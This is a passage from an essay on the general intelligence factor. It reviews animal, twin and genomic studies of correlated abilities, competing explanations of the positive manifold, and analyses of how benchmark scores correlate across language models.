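Members of other species also share a design and carry mutations. If these are enough to produce a strong general factor, animals should have one. Louis Matzel and colleagues tested this in 2003 with 56 mice from a genetically varied stock. They gave the mice five learning tasks that made different demands, such as finding a platform in a pool of water, avoiding a bright light and remembering a signal for a shock. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly too, and one factor accounted for 38 percent of the variance, which is close to the figure for humans.

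However, a shared design and a supply of mutations do not guarantee a strong correlation between abilities. In 2020, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between the abilities of animals in many species and found an average of only 0.19. The factor that Bognár and colleagues found in dogs was also only moderate.

Animal tests may understate the correlation among abilities, because a hungry or frightened animal can do badly on a task it could otherwise manage, and its score may change a good deal from one day to the next. If half the variance in each score is random error, an observed correlation of 0.19 corresponds to a true one of about 0.37, similar to those for short human tests. On the other hand, fear or hunger that lasts through all the tests can lower every score and create a correlation that has nothing to do with intelligence. Shared influences that most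 animals lack, such as schooling and language, may also strengthen the correlation among human scores.

Comparing species gives a different result. *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that counted published reports of five behaviours in 62 primate species: tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and extracting hidden food. Species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many of the others, and a single dimension accounted for 65 percent of the variance. Biologists report more behaviour of every kind in the species they watch most, but later researchers found much the same pattern after allowing for this.

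Some researchers think that the general factor within a species comes from mutational load, while the general factor between species comes from differences in brain anatomy. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues think the two are the same factor at different scales, citing a correlation of 0.92 between estimates of the two, but this holds only for tests on which both individuals and species vary widely. The same abilities could also rise together at both levels for different reasons, since a mutation can impair a brain that evolution has enlarged. Differences in load between individuals largely cancel out in a species' average, so they explain the factor between species poorly. Primate species with somewhat different brains can therefore show a general factor without differing much in mutational load.

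## Generalist genes, pleiotropy and explanations without a common cause

Researchers can estimate how far the same genetic variants influence two abilities without identifying the variants. They found so much overlap that some began to speak of "generalist genes". But overlap can arise in several ways, and three theories explain the positive manifold without a cause common to all abilities.

### Comparing one twin's mathematics with the other's reading

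Identical twins have the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the variants that differ between people. If identical twins are more alike in mathematics than fraternal twins are, geneticists attribute the extra similarity to genes. The gap between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations reflects only half of the genetic effect, so geneticists double it to estimate heritability.

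To study two abilities together, researchers correlate one twin's score on the first ability with the other twin's score on the second. If entirely different genes influenced mathematics and reading, identical twins would be no more alike than fraternal twins in this comparison. The more the genes overlap, the more alike identical twins will be compared with fraternal twins.

Davis, Kovas and colleagues (2008), in *Generalist genes and the Internet generation*, tested 2,541 pairs of ten-year-old British twins online. The children took reading and mathematics tests, and two verbal and two non-verbal tests that the researchers combined into a measure of *g*. One twin's mathematics score correlated with the other twin's *g* at 0.56 in identical pairs and 0.40 in fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference gives an estimate of 0.32 for the genetic contribution to the correlation between mathematics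 and *g*. Within a single child, that correlation was 0.63, so genes accounted for about half of it.

This contribution depends on how strongly genes influence each ability and on how much the genetic influences on the two abilities overlap. To isolate the overlap, geneticists divide the contribution by its largest possible value, the square root of the product of the two heritabilities. The heritabilities were 0.49 and 0.44, so the largest possible value was 0.46, and 0.32 ÷ 0.46 gives a genetic correlation of about 0.7. A fuller model that used all the data together gave 0.75.

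| | Genetic correlation | 95 percent interval | Share of score correlation from genes | Share from shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and mathematics | 0.57 | 0.45 to 0.71 | 47% | 44% |
| Reading and *g* | 0.61 | 0.48 to 0.75 | 46% | 43% |
| Mathematics and *g* | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.86 | 55% | 35% |

The intervals overlap, so the study doesn't establish which pair has the most genes in common, only that all three have many.

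The last column covers shared environment, which means whatever makes twins in one family alike apart from their genes, such as their home or school. It contributed almost as much as genes did to the correlation between reading and mathematics. Children whose surroundings helped them with one subject nearly always had surroundings that helped with the other. Part of the correlation in childhood therefore comes from outside the brain. Kovas and Plomin (2007) note in *Learning Abilities and Disabilities* that shared environment loses much of its influence on mental abilities by adolescence, so it probably matters less to the correlation among adults.

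The twin method assumes that the surroundings of identical twins are no more alike than those of fraternal twins in ways that affect their scores. Identical twins more often dress alike and share playmates, but *The Genetic and Environmental Origins of Learning Abilities and Disabilities* (2007) reports that twins with more similar childhood surroundings are no more alike in intelligence, so the assumption seems reasonable.

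### Generalist genes and specialist genes

Under the generalist genes hypothesis, Kovas and Plomin expected most of the genetic variants that affect reading to affect mathematics too, and many of them to affect memory and spatial ability. Geneticists had not yet found these variants. In the twin studies Kovas and Plomin reviewed, genetic correlations among learning abilities averaged about 0.70, and those among five components of mathematics averaged 0.91. Because these correlations are below 1, Kovas and Plomin also expected some specialist genes.

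*Generalist Genes* (Plomin, Kovas and Haworth, 2007) explains a genetic correlation as the probability that a gene found for one trait will also affect the other. This is right if all the effects are equal. But a genetic correlation of 0.57 could also mean that every relevant gene affects both abilities, in proportions that vary from gene to gene.

Researchers can now estimate genetic correlations from the DNA of unrelated people. They measure how strongly many common genetic variants are associated with each test, then check whether the variants that go with higher scores on one test also go with higher scores on another. *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits* (de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues, 2021) reports these correlations for seven UK Biobank tests, each taken by between 11,000 and 332,000 people. The genetic correlations were all positive and averaged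 0.53. The scores themselves correlated at only 0.23 on average, partly because random error in a short test lowers the correlation between scores but not the genetic correlation.

A genetic general factor accounted for 58 percent of the genetic variance in an average test, but the figure ranged from 9 percent for reaction time to 95 percent for a test in which people connect numbers and letters in alternating order. Thirty regions of the genome were associated with the general factor, and 24 regions, including three of those 30, had effects that did not follow the pattern the factor predicts. One region on chromosome 3 affected four tests of reasoning and planning but had negligible effects on speed and memory, so its effects were general only within a group of related abilities.

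*The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) added five tests of reading and language to the same seven. The general factor now accounted for 47 percent of the genetic variance, leaving 53 percent specific to single tests. Genetic correlations averaged 0.84 among the language tests and 0.59 among the UK Biobank tests, but only 0.32 between the two sets. The language data came mostly from children and the other data from adults over 40, which may explain some of the difference.

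When Procopio and colleagues statistically removed the general factor, the average genetic correlation between tests fell from 0.45 to −0.07. Removing what a set of tests has in common nearly guarantees an average close to zero, so the spread is more informative. The correlations still ranged from −0.72 to 0.66, so a single factor is a poor summary of the genetic influences. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* reported a similar result for twelve UK Biobank tests. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, a model with one factor scored 0.71 and a model with three correlated factors scored 0.96. The genetic influences, like the test scores, seem to form a hierarchy.

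Twin studies also support the existence of specialist genes. *The genetics of specific cognitive abilities* (Procopio, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) combined 77 publications and found that abilities such as processing speed and visual processing were 56 percent heritable on average. The figure was still 53 percent after *g* was removed, though this estimate came from a single twin sample. It is also a percentage of only the variance that remains without *g*. An ability that correlates with *g* at 0.5 keeps three-quarters of its variance, and 53 percent of that is about 40 percent of the original variance.

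These findings weaken the third premise of the shared-design argument, that allocation varies little between brains. People inherit differences in particular strengths as well as in general ability, and in the DNA data the two kinds of difference are about equally large. Critics therefore cannot assume that human allocation is nearly constant, although it may still vary far less than allocation among AI systems.

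### How one variant can affect two abilities

Suppose a genetic variant makes people slightly better at both reading and mathematics. It may improve something that both abilities use, such as the speed at which nerve fibres carry signals. Alternatively, the gene may be active in two parts of the brain that do unrelated work, and the variant may improve each part separately. Or the variant may directly affect only reading, and children who read well may then learn more mathematics from their textbooks. A twin study would find a genetic correlation in all three cases.

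Experiments could help tell these explanations apart. If the variant affects mathematics through reading, extra reading lessons should also raise mathematics scores. We would not expect this if the variant affects both abilities through the speed of nerve fibres, because lessons would not change that speed. Also, if variants influenced mathematics only through reading, each would affect the two abilities in the same proportion. The proportions vary among Chen and colleagues' eight genes, which tentatively suggests more than one route.

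Plomin and colleagues predicted that generalist genes would produce "generalist brains", in which the same variants influence many regions. They noted that two genes often studied in research on thinking, *COMT* and *BDNF*, are active throughout the brain. Such widespread activity is weak evidence that abilities depend on a common mechanism, because a gene that is active everywhere could still affect many unconnected mechanisms.

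Plomin and Deary (2014), in *Genetics and intelligence differences*, acknowledge that the genetic overlap is "compatible with multiple neurocognitive models of causal pathways". On a modular view of the brain, each ability may depend on several mechanisms that have separate genes, and abilities could correlate genetically because they share some of these mechanisms. Plomin and Deary prefer a network view, in which generalist genes act at an earlier stage and influence many brain structures at once, because it is a general principle of genetics that each gene affects many traits and many genes affect each trait. This principle makes the network view plausible but does not exclude the modular one. De la Fuente and colleagues likewise say that their findings cannot by themselves determine what causes the positive manifold.

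### Correlations that come from the choice of partner

Genetic influences on two abilities can also become correlated through cross-trait assortative mating, even if no variant affects both. If good readers tend to have children with people who are good at mathematics, their children will inherit variants that help with reading from one parent and variants that help with mathematics from the other. The two sets of variants will then occur together more often than they would by chance.

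Height and intelligence are a possible example. *The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ* found that women with higher IQs tended to have taller partners (a correlation of 0.18), and so did men with higher IQs (0.11). Such pairings could make the two traits genetically correlated even if no gene affected both. Partners are also unusually similar in intelligence. Plomin and Deary report a correlation of about 0.40 between partners, compared with 0.20 for height and 0.10 for personality.

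Border, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-trait assortative mating is widespread and inflates genetic correlation estimates*, simulated two traits with unrelated genetic influences in a population where partners correlated at 0.5 both within and across the traits. After three generations, people's genetic values for the two traits correlated at 0.24. This correlation was real in the sense that the variants did occur together, but a standard DNA method, which assumes that people mate at random, gave an estimate of 0.44. In data on physical, psychological and psychiatric traits, the correlation between partners predicted 74 percent of the variance in published genetic correlations. The researchers calculated that assortative mating alone could produce estimates about a quarter as large as those observed for the UK Biobank traits, though this varied widely between pairs of traits.

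A study of families supports them. Chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits, so researchers who take account of the parents' DNA can separate a variant's own effects from the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 30 traits. The genetic correlation between education and body mass index shrank from −0.29 to −0.07. Estimates for 22 pairs of traits changed significantly, but many others hardly changed.

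The DNA estimates for mental tests are therefore probably too high, though nobody has shown by how much. Twin estimates are less vulnerable because when parents match across abilities, both identical and fraternal twins become more alike across abilities. Most of the effect therefore disappears when researchers subtract one correlation from the other, and it ends up in the estimate of shared environment instead. Davis and colleagues' genetic correlations of 0.57 to 0.75 are thus fairly good evidence that some of the same variants influence different abilities. Some of what they attributed to homes and schools may result from the parents' choice of partner.

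### Sampling, mutualism and process overlap

Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, which Shalizi adapted for his simulation, explains the positive manifold by chance overlap. If the mind has 100 independent processes and each test draws on 30 of them at random, two tests will share about nine. If a person's score on each test is the sum of their strengths in its 30 processes, the scores will correlate at about 9 ÷ 30, or 0.3. This is also the average correlation among human tests in a review of 322 studies that Plomin and Deary cite.

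The theory can also explain genetic correlations if each process has its own genes, which is essentially the modular account that Plomin and Deary describe. But genetic correlations are often about 0.6, so any two tests would have to share about 60 percent of their heritable processes. That is a lot of overlap for tests as different as vocabulary and spatial puzzles, but it is possible if the processes are very basic.

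In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and help one another to grow. A larger vocabulary makes explanations easier to follow, for example, and better reasoning helps a child to work out what new words mean. In their model each ability has its own limit, set by genes and surroundings, and the other abilities raise the level it finally reaches. With two abilities that help each other equally, the final levels are

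*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *m x*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *m x*₁,

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the separate limits and *m* is the strength of the help. If *m* is 0.2, a child with limits of 96 and 48 ends up at 110 and 70. If the limits are uncorrelated and vary equally, the final levels correlate at 2*m* / (1 + *m*²), or 0.38.

Under mutualism, a gene that directly affects only one ability can appear to be a generalist. When *m* is 0.2, a variant that raises only the first limit also raises the second ability, by a fifth as much as the first. Without any other overlap, *m* would have to be just under a third to produce the genetic correlation of 0.57 between reading and mathematics. The theory also implies that abilities become more closely linked as children develop. Plomin and colleagues report that the genetic overlap among abilities does grow over the life span, but a common cause that gained influence with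 age could also produce this growth.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they argue that each test draws on many processes, some of which other tests share. But in their theory the overlap is mostly in executive processes, such as directing attention and keeping a goal in mind, which tests of all kinds require. Each kind of test also requires more specific processes, such as verbal or spatial ones.

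Thomson's model adds up the processes, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. In process overlap theory, an executive weakness can cause failure however good the specialised processes are. For example, a person's executive processes might succeed on half the questions in any test, and their verbal and spatial processes on 90 percent each. If a correct answer requires both executive and specialised processes to succeed, and they fail independently, the person will score 45 percent on both the verbal and the spatial test. Raising the executive figure to 80 percent would raise both scores to 72 percent, while perfect verbal processes would raise only the verbal score, to 50 percent. Executive processes are therefore a bottleneck, but they are not a single general ability, because there are several of them and each test uses a different selection.

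### What each explanation requires of AI systems

AI systems have no genome, so nothing in them corresponds exactly to pleiotropy, but software could have the pattern of causes that each explanation describes. The explanations also differ on whether training one capacity would improve others in the same system. This matters more for forecasts than whether capacities correlate among existing systems.

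| Explanation in humans | What would have to be true of AI systems | Would training one capacity improve others? |
|---|---|---|
| A variant alters a mechanism that many abilities use | Systems differ in the quality of weights that many tasks use | Only if the training improves those weights for the other tasks too |
| A variant alters several separate mechanisms | One difference in software or hardware affects several separate parts | No |
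| Partners match across abilities | Developers who are good at building one capacity tend to be good at building others | No |
| Sampling | Different tasks use overlapping subskills, and systems differ in those subskills | Yes, as far as it improves the shared subskills |
| Mutualism | Capacities help one another to develop | Yes |
| Process overlap | Many tasks depend on a common bottleneck, and systems differ in it | Only if the training widens the bottleneck |

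Shared weights don't by themselves make a model's abilities correlate positively, though they may look like the closest counterpart of generalist genes. A typical language model uses many of the same weights to write a poem and to debug a program, so a change to them can affect both. Border and colleagues define a genetic variant as pleiotropic if it affects two traits, even if it raises one and lowers the other. Pleiotropy makes the traits correlate positively only if variants tend to affect both in the same direction. Similarly, if adjustments to shared weights that improve programming usually make poetry worse, the two abilities will correlate negatively.

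Mutations usually do harm, so a mutation that affects a mechanism tends to lower all the abilities that depend on it. A bug in a developer's training software tends to have a similar effect. But developers also make deliberate changes, and they may accept a loss in one ability to improve another. We can therefore infer little from human pleiotropy about whether a change to an AI system will move its abilities in the same direction.

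Separate mechanisms in AI can improve together without sharing any weights. A more efficient software library can help both a chess engine and an image classifier, much as one gene can affect two unconnected parts of the brain. But training only the chess engine will not improve the classifier.

Good components of AI systems can come together in a way that loosely resembles assortative mating. A company that hires excellent programmers may also attract excellent mathematicians, and each group may prepare better training material for its own subject. The company's models will then do well at both programming and mathematics, even if neither capacity helps the other. This correlation would disappear if developers specialised.

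If sampling explains the human correlations, it matters whether the overlap comes from the tasks or from the brain. Any system that solves a mathematical problem described in words has to understand the words, so reading and mathematics overlap in both people and machines. But a system could rotate a shape in a graphics program without any of the processes that people use for both rotation and vocabulary. The human correlation is therefore most likely to carry over between tasks that cannot be done well without some of the same subskills, and least likely to do so between tasks that people happen to do with the same parts of the brain.

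Mutualism most strongly supports the expectation that capacities will rise together, because it implies that progress in one causes progress in others. For this to happen in AI, a system must learn its capacities in a way that lets them help one another, as a single network may when it trains on text about many subjects. If a product connected a language model to a separately trained chess engine, neither would help the other learn. The strength of the effect, *m*, may also differ between people and machines, and measuring it in AI requires experiments on transfer.

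A bottleneck can make capacities correlate only while systems differ in how much it limits them. An AI agent that loses track of its goal after an hour will fail at long tasks in programming, research and accounting, so agents that keep to their goals for longer will do better at all three. Once every leading agent can keep to its goal for as long as the work requires, this bottleneck will no longer cause correlations among them, and their remaining differences will depend more on what each developer trained its agent to do.

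## Whether abilities correlate across language models

Researchers who look for a general factor in AI treat language models like people taking intelligence tests, with benchmarks as the tests, and check whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others. So far they do, and the correlations are usually stronger than those among people. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI capacities are unrelated, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the human correlation is a poor guide to AI, because models' scores may correlate for different reasons than people's do, and those reasons may not last.

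### How strong the correlations are

In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues made an early attempt to study how abilities correlate across language models, using only 29 models. According to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, scores on the 34 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, and Burnell's team described them with three factors: language modelling, reasoning and comprehension.

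Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. From 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share a model, they kept 591 that seemed different enough from one another. The models had taken twelve tests of mathematics, reading, common sense and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance. Reviews of human tests report lower average correlations, of about 0.3 to 0.5.

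Some of this strength comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the twelve used questions from a single collection of exams, MMLU, and the three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically the same test. But the five mathematical tests correlated with the seven others at 0.64 on average, which is still above the human range. Random error also weakens correlations, and these scores contained little of it because models don't get tired or nervous and half of the tests had more than 500 questions. Among the six shorter tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

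Ilić and Gignac were reluctant to call their factor intelligence. An intelligence test is supposed to present unfamiliar problems, whereas a language model may have trained on material very like the test. They suggested that the factor might instead represent achievement, which is what a school exam measures. They gave the example of Watson, a program IBM designed for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where it beat two champions in 2011. One psychologist thought Watson would probably do badly on reasoning tasks. Achievement depends on teaching, so if benchmarks measure achievement, some models may do well on every benchmark because their developers taught them all the relevant material.

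The models in that study are now old, and on average they solved only 18 percent of the word problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Studies of newer models have found a general factor at least as strong. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement between the three-factor and one-factor results partly to sets of tests that cover too few kinds of ability.

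A broader set of tests seems to weaken the general factor. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers benchmarks that include operating a computer, playing games and answering questions about videos. The first principal component accounted for about half of the variance. Even this figure may be somewhat too high. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This method assumes that models with similar scores on some tests have similar scores on others, so it may create some of the correlation.

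In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how models ranked on each pair of 17 benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a programming test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

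### What model size and release date contribute

Kearns studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. When Kearns removed the part of each score that the model's size predicted, the average fell to 0.48 and the correlations between a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but most of it remains.

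Kearns drew the stronger conclusion that the general factor in earlier studies was an illusory stand-in for size. In a standard analysis with five factors, the largest accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the factors captured. Its share fell to 41 percent when Kearns transformed the scores to allow for the S-shaped effect of size and added each model's size to the analysis. However, the share was also 41 percent when Kearns transformed the scores and left size out, so the transformation seems to have caused the drop, not the information about size.

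Size explains only part of the general factor. Among Ilić and Gignac's models, the number of weights correlated with the factor at 0.54, and most of the improvement came below about 10 billion weights. Models of the same size also differ in their training data and methods. Even if size did explain the whole factor, the correlation among abilities would still be real, and size would be a general parameter, as the defenders suppose. The only mistake would be to treat the factor as a skill that models have.

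Release date is a more troublesome influence, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks whose models span many years will correlate strongly. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Any reasonable test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL, so a correlation produced this way mostly reflects progress over time.

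### Krakauer's test of the time trend

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to separate the general factor from progress over time. He collected scores for 39 well-known models released between 2019 and 2025. Many scores were missing, so his main analysis used the 19 models with results on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (contest mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science). The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance.

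For each benchmark, Krakauer then fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. The distances still correlated positively for all ten pairs of benchmarks, at 0.71 on average, and the first component described 77 percent of their variance. A model that was better at programming than its release date predicted was usually also better than predicted at science.

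This is good evidence that the correlation doesn't come just from models improving over time, though it is based on only 19 models. It doesn't remove the effect of size, because developers often release large and small versions of a model together, as Anthropic did with Claude 3, and the larger version is usually better at most things.

Krakauer also divided the models into periods and found that the first component had weakened over time. The table shows the share of variance that component accounted for, first for four benchmarks and then with GPQA Diamond added.

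| Period | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | |

He attributes the fall to developers' choices. In 2023 they were all training larger models on more data, so the models differed mainly in how far they had been scaled up. Later, some developers concentrated on long reasoning and others on programming or tool use, and their models became less alike. If he is right, allocation has begun to vary more among language models, as the critics would expect.

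The explanation is plausible, but the figures are too uncertain to establish it. With seven models, an observed correlation of 0.71 between two benchmarks is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.1 to 0.95. Krakauer ran a permutation test, shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times to see what chance alone would produce. The first component was larger than chance would explain in every analysis he tested, including those of both seven-model periods. This supports a general factor in each period, but it does not test whether the factor weakened between them.

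No second component passed the same test. Krakauer describes a possible new dimension after September 2024 that separates models good at long reasoning from models good at recall, but he had only four models from that period, too few to test. He also reports that the general component "rotated" by 6.4 degrees, meaning the weights of the benchmarks changed, when one model, DeepSeek V3, entered the sample. The change was slight, since the old and new weights have a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical. Leaving DeepSeek V3 out of the full sample moved the component by 5.6 degrees, so the rotation may reflect one unusual model more than a change in the field.

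Progress over time may also explain part of the fall. Krakauer argues that progress can hardly affect the results within a six-month period, but the earlier of his two main periods lasted thirteen months. Over his whole sample, contest mathematics scores rose by 34 points a year. The 92 percent figure may therefore include some of the inflation he removed from the full sample.

The share could have fallen from 92 to 77 percent because systems' general levels became more alike, even if the systems did not become more specialised. In the simple model in which each system has a general level and a set of specialisations, a share of 92 percent means that general level has 11.5 times the variance of specialisation, and a share of 77 percent means 3.3 times. If specialisation stayed the same, the standard deviation of general levels would have had to shrink by only a little under half to produce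 the fall. Some narrowing is likely, because the average score rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods, and models close to full marks have less room to differ.

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. Spearman found an average correlation of 0.78 between tests in a group of low ability and 0.47 in a group of normal ability (Hernández-Orallo, 2019, *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*). He thought general ability mattered less to people who already had plenty of it. Arthur Jensen pointed out that the more able groups also varied less, which by itself would weaken the correlations. Hernández-Orallo did not find Spearman's pattern in game-playing programs or simple artificial agents, so it is not a general law of AI. But Jensen's explanation could still apply to Krakauer's models.

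### Why the negative residuals do not show trade-offs

After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that, apart from the general factor, getting better at one thing means getting worse at another. Knowledge, for example, would trade off against programming.

The method itself produces a negative average correlation. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, between 0.44 and 0.46, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average from its five scores. After that subtraction, the five remainders add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on at least one other, whatever its abilities.

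The size of the effect follows from the same fact. A sum that is always zero has no variance. The variance of a sum is the variance of each part plus the covariance of each part with every other part. If each of the five remainders has variance *v*, and the average correlation between them is *r*, then

5*v* + 20*rv* = 0, so *r* = −1/4.

Krakauer's figure of −0.24 is almost exactly what this calculation predicts, and it would have been about the same even if no capacities traded off against each other. With four benchmarks, the forced average is −1/3, so it is unsurprising that four of the six pairs in his four-benchmark analysis were negative in both main periods.

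The differences between pairs are more informative than the average. The residual correlation was 0.59 between contest mathematics and postgraduate science and 0.53 between school mathematics and programming, but −0.80 between school mathematics and postgraduate science. Models thus differ in their relative strengths, and these strengths come in groups, much as verbal and spatial abilities do in people. However, relative strength is different from absolute performance. When Krakauer removed only the time trend, school mathematics and postgraduate science correlated at 0.47, so models that beat the trend at one usually beat it at the other too.

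That positive correlation could still hide a trade-off between abilities, as it can among animals that differ in how much food they find. A researcher would have to hold a model's resources fixed and change what it trains on to reveal the trade-off.

### Necessary or contingent

Defenders of the general factor can cite these positive correlations, while critics can cite how they depend on the sample. A third view is that the correlation across AI systems is real but depends on how developers currently build them. Before the present generation of language models existed, Hernández-Orallo asked whether, if developers test their systems on a very wide range of tasks, the systems that are better at some tasks will also be better at others, and whether that is "a necessary or a contingent property". He also asked whether AI systems could become more powerful without becoming more general.

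Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each capacity needs its own work, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. If developers began to work on only some capacities, the others would keep improving along with them in the deep world but not in the contingent one.

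Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in the second principal component of its data. Models scored high on this component if they were good at agentic work, such as office tasks or operating a computer, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

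The contrast is weaker than it sounds. Because every benchmark has a positive weight in the first component, any second component must have both positive and negative weights. Claudiness shows that Claude models were better at agentic work than their overall level would suggest, not that Anthropic sacrificed mathematics to achieve this. The component was also only slightly larger than one would expect from random data. Epoch AI gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to buy if improving one general ability were enough. But they might also buy it because training on many specialised tasks improves a model at other tasks.

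The controlled experiments with compute count against an extreme version of the contingent view, since scores on most benchmarks rose without separate work on each. This happened because the training text was broad, and the developers chose to make it broad. Most likely, compute and better methods improve many capacities together once a developer has decided to train a model on nearly everything, but that decision is itself contingent. A company that trained only on chemistry could spend as much on compute and get a different pattern.

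### Which systems to count

Psychologists can estimate how abilities correlate among a country's adults by testing a random sample of them. No comparable population of AI systems exists. A researcher might count every model on a public website, the best model from each company or every system in commercial use, and these could give quite different correlations. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, describe the statistical *g* as a property of a population, so researchers who do not know what population they have sampled cannot say which population's general factor they have found. Hernández-Orallo adds that the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among tests, is a property of the tests and the population together.

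The most obvious difficulty is that many models are adapted copies of others. People often take a free model, train it a little further and upload the result under a new name. Variants inherit their original's strengths and weaknesses, so 500 variants of five originals contain little more information about the population than the five would, and a pattern that arose by chance among the five would look firmly established. Ilić and Gignac tried three ways of removing near-duplicates, which left 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, and the results were similar each time. But their strictest method compared only names and sizes, so it could miss variants with unrelated names. The median model had 7.2 billion weights, about the size of Mistral 7B, a free model that many people have adapted, which suggests that many variants remained. Kearns kept nearly every model on the public leaderboard, although the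 leaderboard's models had only 64 distinct architectures.

Training data overlaps too, since most developers use much the same text from the internet. This overlap can't produce a correlation by itself, but it limits specialisation, so models differ mainly in size and quality of training. Shared data has some of the same effect on language models as the shared design of our species has on people, and a strong general factor among models is compatible with the critics' account of why human abilities correlate.

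Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals will look at. If a company with plenty of money can prepare its models for all the famous tests and a company with little money can prepare for none, scores on those tests will correlate across models even if untested abilities do not. Persuasion, for example, matters in many arguments about superintelligent AI, but Ilić and Gignac, Kearns and Krakauer did not test it. Selective release may instead weaken correlations. Kearns notes that companies may publish only models that do well in internal testing. If a company releases a model that is weak at mathematics only when it is strong at something else, abilities will correlate less across the released models than across all the models the company trained.

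Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that developers have not prepared them for, and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. Outsiders rarely know what a model trained on, so it is hard for them to tell which tasks are unusual. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test when they gave ten models three tasks from neuropsychology: solving abstract puzzles, searching for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' combined score on these tasks correlated at 0.86 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks, which favours a broad general factor. However, scores on the picture version of the puzzles correlated with that average at only 0.09. This low figure may be due to chance, because with at most ten models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

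All these samples contain only language models, or language models that can also take in images, so they exclude the specialised systems on which critics base much of their case. Even adding people to the sample makes a single scale fit less well. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as further test-takers. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but little better than guessing on postgraduate science questions, while many models have done the opposite. No single scale can rank both groups correctly on both tests. The paper's main single-scale index leaves out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

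A version with four dimensions (abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests) predicted withheld scores much better than a single scale did. The number four is uncertain because only 6 percent of the table of scores was filled in. Without extra assumptions, such as that each new model in a family is probably better than the last, repeated runs produced different dimensions.

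## Whether developers can separate capacities by design and training

The correlations among abilities in today's language models reflect what companies have chosen to build so far. Companies have also built systems that outdo every human at one task and can do nothing else. People specialise only by practising, and a chess grandmaster who has spent thousands of hours on chess can still hold a conversation, read a map and learn to cook. Since no human excels at chess and lacks all other abilities, we cannot use human correlations to predict what happens when a designer leaves those other abilities out.

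### A chess engine and AlphaFold

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, takes as input a chess position, including whose turn it is and a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether a player may still castle. It searches millions of positions a second, uses a small neural network to estimate who is winning in them, and outputs a move. The search and the network work only for chess, because the search follows the rules of chess and the network's inputs are pieces on squares. Programmers can make Stockfish stronger by improving either part, but the stronger version will still be unable to play draughts or read a letter.

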